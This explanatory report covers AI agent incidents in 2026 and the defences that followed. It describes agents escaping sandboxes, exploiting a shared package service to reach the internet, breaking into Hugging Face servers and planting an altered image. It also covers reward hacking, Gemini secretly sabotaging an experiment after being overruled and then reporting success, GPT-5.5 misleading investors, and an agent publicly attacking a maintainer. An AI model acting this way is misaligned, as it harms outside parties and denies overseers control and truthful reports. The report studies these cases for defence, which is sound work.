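On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it exploited the package service to get out. Agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

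The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, it used this access to upload a specially constructed dataset. When Hugging Face's server processed the dataset, the server returned some of its own confidential data, including credentials. Like Hardy's compiler, the server had access that ordinary users lacked.

Other agents reproduced the method, and hundreds began targeting Hugging Face. By that afternoon they could run commands on one of its servers, and they eventually ran commands on 41. They went from access to one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

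Agents also reached part of Hugging Face's build pipeline. On 13 July, one changed a private repository, opened a draft proposal and started the project's automated checks. The proposal's description made it look like routine diagnostics. The checks ran the agent's code, although nobody merged the change or included it in a release.

The attack had mostly subsided by this time. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

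### How OpenAI learned what had happened

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It reported "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July, some took over a machine that ran the package service and then gained administrator control of a research cluster. In a separate run, agents based on another unreleased model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service. They used these to make themselves administrators again without repeating the original attack.

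An alert about unusual account activity that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service. These findings connected the two cases, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the disclosure came a week after the breach.

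OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert on 27 June was a clear warning, because responders already knew that agents were communicating and using the service to reach other systems. Stopping that one evaluation would have ended the immediate activity, but later runs could still have used the same service.

The discovery on 5 July gave OpenAI a better opportunity because the service was offline and the company had paused several evaluations. Its engineers could have kept them paused until each agent had a separate area that no other agent could read. That might not have prevented every exploit, but it would have removed the agents' main way of sharing them. Instead, OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days later, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within the week. OpenAI has since removed the package service from these sandboxes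 and made other changes to its network and monitoring.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their evidence came from 7 July or later. Their work did not cover the notes in May, the later break-in at OpenAI or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

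After the second visit, the investigators warned that they had records for only a minority of the agent activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, or records of individual agents' work. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their senders. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely sender of six more, and estimated that they had records of slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

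Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read and summarise them. They caught it making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

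OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators say they note any removals that were important to their conclusions. They couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had made it inaccessible. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing judgments, but they stand by their conclusions.

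Their count of messages is more reliable than their account of motives, because they counted entries directly in a copy of the board but relied on one model's reading of other models' reasoning for the motives. The two reports are also not fully independent, since both use OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' instructions. Wijk and colleagues describe them in part, reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness.

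### A trusted name with altered content

The agents also tried to make the package service deliver an altered software image under a trusted name. An image is a copy of a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Computers often request an image by name and run whatever they receive.

OpenAI traces this attempt to 9 July. Agents used a password they had found online to place an altered image in an outside account. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw to make the package service fetch this image and store it under the name of a genuine image from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Any machine that later requested the genuine image could have received the altered one.

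The aim was to pass the test, in which each agent had to attack a target program running in a separate container. If that container started from the altered image, the agent could run commands inside it and complete its task.

OpenAI confirmed that the swap inside the service had worked, but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the altered image. It reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the fixes. Comparing the image with a fingerprint recorded elsewhere would have revealed the change, as with the plugins in Plugin4Shell.

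Wijk and colleagues are more cautious about how far the attempt got. They found that agents built altered versions of many targets and "seem to have" got them into the service's storage, but the researchers never saw the service deliver one in place of the original. They had no time to check whether the plan could have worked, and think it plausible that the targets would never have come from that storage. OpenAI, which knows its systems better, says that a newly created or restarted target could have run the altered image automatically.

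Both reports describe an attempt that stopped just before the hand-off. The agents needed a target to restart and tried hard to make one do so. Some looked for volunteers willing to crash their own targets, even though a volunteer would almost certainly lose its task if the experiment failed. One volunteer was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Containers sometimes reset without any obvious cause, but the investigators saw no case of agents deliberately triggering a reset.

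On 13 July, agents regained administrator control of the package service, which Wijk and colleagues say would have made such a swap easy. Their evidence ends that day, so only OpenAI's investigation supports the conclusion that nothing ran the altered image during the following week.

The reports also differ on how the image relates to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the attempt played no part in the events that led to the break-in. That may be true of the technical steps, but the two efforts shared a goal. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators classified, 25 gave resetting a target as one reason for joining the attack. The main coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems might control the targets, and apparently lost interest when other agents found no connection.

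### Which parts were indirect influence?

The incident included indirect influence, sandbox escape and ordinary hacking, sometimes on the same day:

| Step | What made it possible | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes for one another | Permission to write in the package service | Neither, because the readers had no extra authority |
| The service contacts websites for agents | The service's own internet connection | Indirect influence through a flaw |
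| Agents become administrators of the service and run commands in it | Flaws in the service | Sandbox escape |
| Agents take control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes | A failure of the isolation itself | Sandbox escape |
| Hugging Face's server returns its own secrets | The server's access to those secrets | Indirect influence |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Flaws and stolen credentials | Break-in |
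| The service stores an altered image under a trusted name | Other machines' trust in the name | Attempted indirect influence, with no known hand-off |

The second row is the most debatable, because OpenAI installed the package service both to supply software and to keep sandboxes from contacting public sites directly. The service therefore needed the repairs for indirect influence and the repairs for escape.

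Indirect influence and the notes helped agents escape by giving them information and access they couldn't get inside their own sandboxes. On 26 June, agents shared a technique for misusing the service's connection, and about 14 hours later agents gained administrator control. OpenAI doesn't say that sharing the technique led to this, but it says agents used the board throughout this period to share commands, results and credentials. The keys left in the service later gave a different group of agents the same control.

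Escaping from a sandbox was also of limited use on its own. The agent that took over its virtual machine on 9 July still couldn't reach the internet and had to go back to the package service to get past the network controls.

It is less clear whether the agents needed the message board. Two of them took over their virtual machines separately, and the first Hugging Face credentials were already public. Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone, but say this is hard to judge without further experiments. The board's benefit is clearest for tests that ended the run of the agent that carried them out, because only other agents, reading the board, could use the results.

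### The regulatory response

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that get out of a test environment. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, although the Act exempts research.

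## Why do agents take such routes when nobody asks them to?

Developers train agents to get results, but the software that scores those results often can't detect how an agent got them. An agent that uses a forbidden resource can earn the same reward as one that did the work properly, so training makes it more likely to use such a resource again. Most of the public evidence fits this explanation. It is less clear what the models understood while they were causing harm, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about that.

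### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, if developers train an agent to tidy an office calendar and the scorer only counts the double bookings that remain, the agent can get full marks by deleting every meeting.

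While investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found real examples of agents being rewarded for taking such routes. One agent in training had to recreate a program without seeing the original, although it could test inputs on a hidden copy. It found a flaw that gave it access to the copy and submitted the original program as its own work. Another agent had to set the time shown on a post on a practice social media site, which offered no way to do this. It searched the surrounding system, gave itself administrator powers and changed the time.

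OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from earlier training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. They also cheated more, though mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a project's history. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common as before, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

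OpenAI thinks the messages came from training in which models share work through an official tool. Some models learned to collaborate by other means when that tool was off. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board existed, which probably made it easier for agents to think of the idea again in July.

A rising trend doesn't prove that the rewards caused the behaviour, because models also become more capable during training and so find more routes of every kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

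Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a similar result from November 2025, when an experimental Anthropic model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do either.

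These experiments used many more flawed tasks than ordinary training would, but such flaws are not rare. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included loopholes, broken tasks and configuration errors. Staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Two months earlier, the company had undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer.

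### Tasks with no permitted solution

Impossible tasks make reward hacking worse because honest attempts at them earn nothing. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task that nobody can complete properly. It fails honestly in 98, and in the other two it finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked. Only those two attempts earn a reward, so training makes only that behavior more likely. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to find them all.

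Impossible tasks can also push a trained agent towards forbidden routes during a test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's version of ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

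(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Either way, agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. Developers want agents to be persistent because hard problems often take many attempts, but a persistent agent may keep looking for a workaround when a person would report that the task was broken.

Giving agents a way to stop can make them less likely to take such routes. In one of Anthropic's exercises, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its target machine shut down automatically at 24 hours. Researchers replayed the run but told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing the target. In another exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work.

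Training can also teach a model to accept failure. Anthropic had some tasks that rewarded a model only if it stopped at a legitimate obstacle. It left them out of the final version of Claude Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

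### Anthropic's four incidents

These two failed exercises are among four incidents that Anthropic has disclosed. Anthropic reported three of them on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. One of the three involved the malicious package that a security company's scanner ran. The review missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

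All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises that the same outside partner had built, with the same false assurance that there was no internet access. The model's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text, with no limits set on where it could look.

| Model | What else in the set-up contributed | What the model did | How the model described its target |
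|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up failed | Took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | Copied and altered a real company's user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clues in the exercise pointed towards a real software registry | Published a malicious package and used the credentials it collected | Simulated |
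| Internal research model | The target shut down during the run | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if its partner's exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. But it withdrew its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures in September, after a longer investigation. That view had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

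### Bad set-up or bad behaviour?

The UK AI Security Institute's July tests help to separate the two, because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, so the other models did so in only one of their 79.

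The set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between models in the same challenge, though it may have contributed to the behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet and was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Less dramatic cases have occurred on ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

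- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the agent's own browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less serious than in the four cybersecurity incidents.

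Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The tip could do harm only if detectives acted on it, and the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

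Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. That gap was the developers' mistake, but they had not asked the model to invent a witness. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

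### Did the models think it was a simulation?

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Its instructions supported this, and so did its training, since much of a model's training takes place in simulated settings. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true in those episodes.

To test how far this belief explained the incident, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action the model had taken during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

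The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package, with and without added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, the evidence should have made the attack less common.

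The model abandoned its original route only when it was told explicitly that the connection led to the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it searched for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work followed the reminder.

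Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools produced a signal that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation because it had identified its target as a real company. Its mistake was about permission. It assumed that the organisers had arranged access, and it almost never checked. In replays, it took some action against the real website 69% of the time. Proof that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and almost all of the remaining activity was reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the activity completely.

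The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic presented this in July as an encouraging sign. Later replays made it look more like luck, since the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of them.

A mistaken belief therefore only partly explains the incidents. Mythos 5 and the internal research model both interpreted the evidence in the way that let them continue, and the narrow pursuit of a result explains this better than a mistaken belief does.

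### Motives of the model's own

An agent might also act on a preference unrelated to its task. The best evidence for this comes from the simulations of covert sabotage in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes models that helped with fraud and coached people to disclose confidential information.

In one scenario, an AI company planned to train away the internal signals a model used to examine its own states. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was running the experiment, had objected that the model would then be unable to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini replaced some of the experiment's data so that the planned change had no effect, then reported a routine success. It admitted the replacement only when the leader asked direct questions. The harm would have come through a hand-off, because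 the training software accepted the altered data and the researchers would have relied on the report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention in 20 runs, and ten other models hid none in 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

Gemini was working against the task it had been given, so trying to get a high score doesn't explain this well. But the researchers had written the earlier objection into the scenario, so Gemini may have been continuing a role. It also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

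In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could cause harm by obeying its user or by defying him. The user, the founder of a fictional company, asked it to tell investors how much money they would get back. In one run, the model sent a misleading figure to 11 investors and removed the record of a suspicious payment to the founder, though it later refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another run, it recognised the fraud and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The warning may have been well meant, but the model was still deciding for itself who should receive private information.

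Lynch and colleagues also cite a real case. A volunteer who maintained a public software project rejected a change proposed by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The attack could look like resentment, but it also fits the pursuit of a task, because the agent needed the volunteer's approval to get its change into the project.

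Apparent motives can also come from imitation. Anthropic's models had threatened blackmail in earlier tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. An imitated motive can do as much damage as any other, but developers would have to change a different part of training to correct it.

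In the real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. The agents in OpenAI's incident tried to hide cheating from automated scorers, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Narrow pursuit of a score is therefore the best-supported explanation of these cases. That pursuit can still become broader. The model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments became strongly motivated to score well on many kinds of tasks.

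### What the published rates count

The highest published rates come from tests designed to find failures, and the lowest come from monitoring everyday activity. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives some of the few figures from everyday monitoring. It reports that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and made unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%.

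| Rate | What it counts | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 | Runs with at least one severely harmful action | Simulated cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution |
| 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5, 0% for Mythos 5.1 | Runs in which the model tried to leave its sandbox | Simulated software tasks that required crossing a boundary |
| 21% for Mythos 5 | Runs with unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations | UK AISI's challenge with live internet access |
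| 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Runs with hidden sabotage | One simulated scenario, chosen because it revealed failures |
| Under 0.01% for Mythos Preview | Responses that got around a restriction | Anthropic's automated monitoring |

A rate per response can't be compared directly with a rate per run, because one long task may contain thousands of responses. If 0.01% of responses got around a restriction, each independently of the others, a task with 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The true figure could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and such responses probably cluster in a few difficult tasks. The monitoring figures also exclude any that the monitors missed.

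Rates from tests may overstate the danger in ordinary use. Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke harm in the exercise with no permitted solution, and the company doesn't know how often customers' agents face similar conditions. If a model causes harm in a third of such situations, but they arise in only one task in 10,000, it causes harm in about one task in 30,000. Safeguards also matter, since OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

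The test was also simulated, so one of the models' excuses was true. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They might behave better in a setting they recognised as real, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

Tests can also understate the danger. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs about whether it was real.

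Anthropic's overall risk rating had risen from very low to low by August 2026. The rating is a judgment about possible catastrophes, not a measured frequency. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* reports that the very low rating, for Claude Opus 4.6, was based largely on the fact that similar earlier models had been widely used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. Such a record is less reassuring when a new model behaves as differently from earlier ones as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's challenge.

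## How far can tighter limits prevent indirect influence?

Tighter limits can remove the hand-offs that an agent's work doesn't need, but not the ones that deliver the work. For example, the office agent's notes are useless unless the nightly program reads them. The office could still restrict that program to editing the calendars of people invited to a meeting, so that a false note would send six people to the wrong room instead of forty.

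### Six measures and the hand-offs they remove

| Measure | Hand-off it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, separate credentials | A service uses broad powers for an agent that needs only one of them | Harm within the narrow power |
| Denial by default | A service that nobody meant the agent to reach carries out its request | Every function of the approved services |
| Approval before the agent changes anything that runs automatically | An editor or build pipeline runs the agent's settings or instructions unseen | Approval without careful reading |
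| The same limits for helper programs as for the agent | A helper does something the agent may not do | Helpers that need wider access to work at all |
| Isolated shared services | A machine with more authority picks up something an agent left in a shared service | Flaws in the service itself |
| No network route through intermediaries | A service contacts the internet for the agent | People and programs that carry the work out later |

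A narrow credential permits one task and expires soon afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, recommends such credentials because the attack on Hugging Face escalated through a single shared service with more access than it needed. Separate credentials also let an operator cut off one agent without stopping the others. In Claude Cowork, the user's own credentials stay on the real computer. The virtual machine gets a weaker credential for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own credentials.

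The permissions attached to a credential matter too. Anthropic points out that a company can use an agent that can only read a database far more widely than one that can change a live database. Cowork similarly lets users share folders with read-only access, read and write access, or full access except for deletion.

Denying access by default closes routes that the operator has forgotten or never knew about. But approving a destination gives the agent access to all of its functions, as the theft from Cowork showed.

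Requiring approval works best for the few files that can start a program, such as editor settings and pipeline instructions. An agent fixing a spelling mistake has no reason to change them, so a request to do so stands out.

Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, helper programs need the agent's limits too, including editor add-ons that run files from the workspace.

Isolating a shared service stops agents from reading or changing what other agents have stored there. OpenAI did not isolate the service in its 6 July repair, so the agents' message board soon returned.

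The last measure is the hardest to check, because an agent without an internet connection can still reach the internet through any connected service it can use. An operator has to examine every service the agent can reach, then every service those can reach.

### Human approval

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention to these requests. Users approved about 93% of them, which doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But a rare harmful request then arrives after many harmless ones, when the user is used to saying yes.

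Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They had largely switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic considers this kind of monitoring fallible as well, since the user has to notice that something is going wrong. That becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

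Approval requests fell by 84% after a sandbox was introduced, but that figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented. The sandbox protects users because its limits apply to every action, including those a tired person would have approved. Anthropic went further with Cowork. Its typical user is an office worker who can't be expected to evaluate a programmer's command, so its boundary is fixed and doesn't depend on the user's judgment.

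In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, getting past both human approval and the model's defences. The employee who pasted in the harmful prompt had, in effect, approved the whole job in advance. Anthropic explains that the model's defences look for departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

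The remedy was to limit the environment, because such limits don't depend on anyone's intentions. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the upload even if the model had considered it legitimate, and a file boundary would have kept the model from accessing the credentials. The 25 attempts all used one prompt, so their 96% success rate is not a general rate for such tricks, but it is high enough to rule out relying on the model to recognise them.

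After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's own agents read the messages there, which meant an agent might act on the security team's discussion. The team added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so that they would notice if any agent picked it up.

Human approval is still useful for some actions. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal call it the right boundary for irreversible actions with serious consequences. But if every meaningful action needs approval, they write, the person is "still operating the system one click at a time". An operator therefore has to decide which few hand-offs need a person's full attention, and make the rest safe in another way.

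### Three designs that put control outside the agent

Brooker (2026) recommends enclosing an agent in a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer of outside software that decides which tools the agent may use and how. A deterministic layer always gives the same answer to the same request, however persuasive the text around it. Training and careful instructions, by contrast, only change what an agent tends to do.

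Microsoft applied this idea to Azure SRE Agent, which works on companies' live cloud systems. Mehta and Agarwal already used narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but after a year in production they concluded that restricting the agent was not enough on its own. They now assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because planted text misleads it or because it makes a mistake. They therefore moved control into the runtime, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its actions. They also keep controls where the agent can't inspect or influence them, since it might otherwise switch them off or get around them.

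Ghosh designed Tracekit Box to check every exit from a virtual machine. The machine has no network card, so nothing can leave it except through a few channels run by the host computer. These channels handle commands from the host, outside connections, credentials, requests to the AI model and the finished work. At each one, a separate program that the agent can't reach decides whether to let the request through and signs a record of the decision. If that program is missing, the system won't run.

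The agent in Tracekit Box holds placeholders instead of real passwords. The host swaps in a real password only when a request goes to the service that the password belongs to, so a stolen placeholder is useless anywhere else. If the agent requests a destination that isn't on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

*SideKernel*, the sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, starts from the problem that people often don't use the sandboxes they have. Its developer, Dimitrios Prasakis, surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The obstacles included setting up the sandbox and sharing files with it. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the results as anecdotal.

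| Design | Where control sits | What its makers tested or observed | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | In the runtime around the model | A year of use on live systems | Irreversible actions, which still need a person |
| Tracekit Box | At each exit from a virtual machine | 13 end-to-end checks, all passed; automated tests with malformed input, which found nine problems, all fixed | What the agent sends to an approved service, and what that service does next |
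| *SideKernel* | Around a virtual machine on the user's computer | Whether it and similar products have 23 features that users need | Files that the user shares with the sandbox |

None of these results measures how often the design stops attacks. Ghosh's checks confirm that the limits work as intended, for example that the machine has no network connection and that a password doesn't leave in the wrong part of a request. Prasakis's 23 tests measure convenience rather than security, and he scored *SideKernel*, which he built himself. To reduce his bias, he counted a feature only if the product's documentation or interface offered it. *SideKernel* and a commercial rival from Docker scored highest.

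The gaps in these tools' protection matter more for indirect influence than the test results do. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box controls whom the agent may contact but not what it sends them. An approved service that fetches material for its users could pass the agent's data to somebody else, which is close to what OpenAI's package service did. *SideKernel* aims to protect the parts of the computer that the user hasn't shared with the sandbox. That excludes the shared folder, where Pillar's researchers found editors running files that an agent had written. Tracekit Box does cover that hand-off, because a file reaches the user's project only after a separate decision.

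### OpenAI's new network and isolation rules

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that denying its agents direct internet access wasn't enough when they could reach shared services, cloud systems or private network links that led outside. It now bars high-risk work from both direct and indirect ("transitive") internet access. Agents doing such work can get internet material only from a service that stores copies of it. Other research projects may be allowed, case by case, to have that service fetch live pages.

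OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding computer cluster. Further controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

The reason for having two sets of controls is simple arithmetic. If one layer fails with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

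*p*₁ × *p*₂

If two layers fail independently, each once in 100 attacks, they fail together once in 10,000. But a service that both layers trust, as the package service was trusted in July, can cause both to fail at once, so that calculation no longer holds.

Finding every intermediary has proved difficult. In September, a research agent in one of OpenAI's training sandboxes reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Ghosh says the network filter didn't cover this system. Almost every networked computer uses it, but few people think of it as a way to send messages. Tracekit Box closes the route by having the host, rather than the virtual machine, do all look-ups.

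In October, OpenAI went further and built what it calls an "offline world" for training and testing its most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate test is far better than finding them through a break-in at another company, but a design made with the July attack in mind still had all three.

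Such tests need repeating because, as OpenAI notes, gaps often appear after several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks important to security. The company plans to have its own models keep testing whether the limits still hold.

### Costs in usefulness and visibility

The claude.ai chat service is the safest and most limited of Anthropic's products. It runs Claude's code in a temporary container on Anthropic's computers, with no access to the user's files and no workspace that lasts beyond the session. Anthropic says this keeps the possible damage minimal but also limits what Claude can do.

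Cowork shows how developers can end up loosening a strict design to keep an agent useful. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

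Anthropic also moved tool servers installed on the user's computer out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine was updated. Some could never run inside it because they had to work with programs on the real computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software that a user installs, and companies' administrators decide which to allow. This is a reasonable choice, but it gives up the rule that helpers should have the same limits as the agent, and each tool that an administrator allows adds a hand-off.

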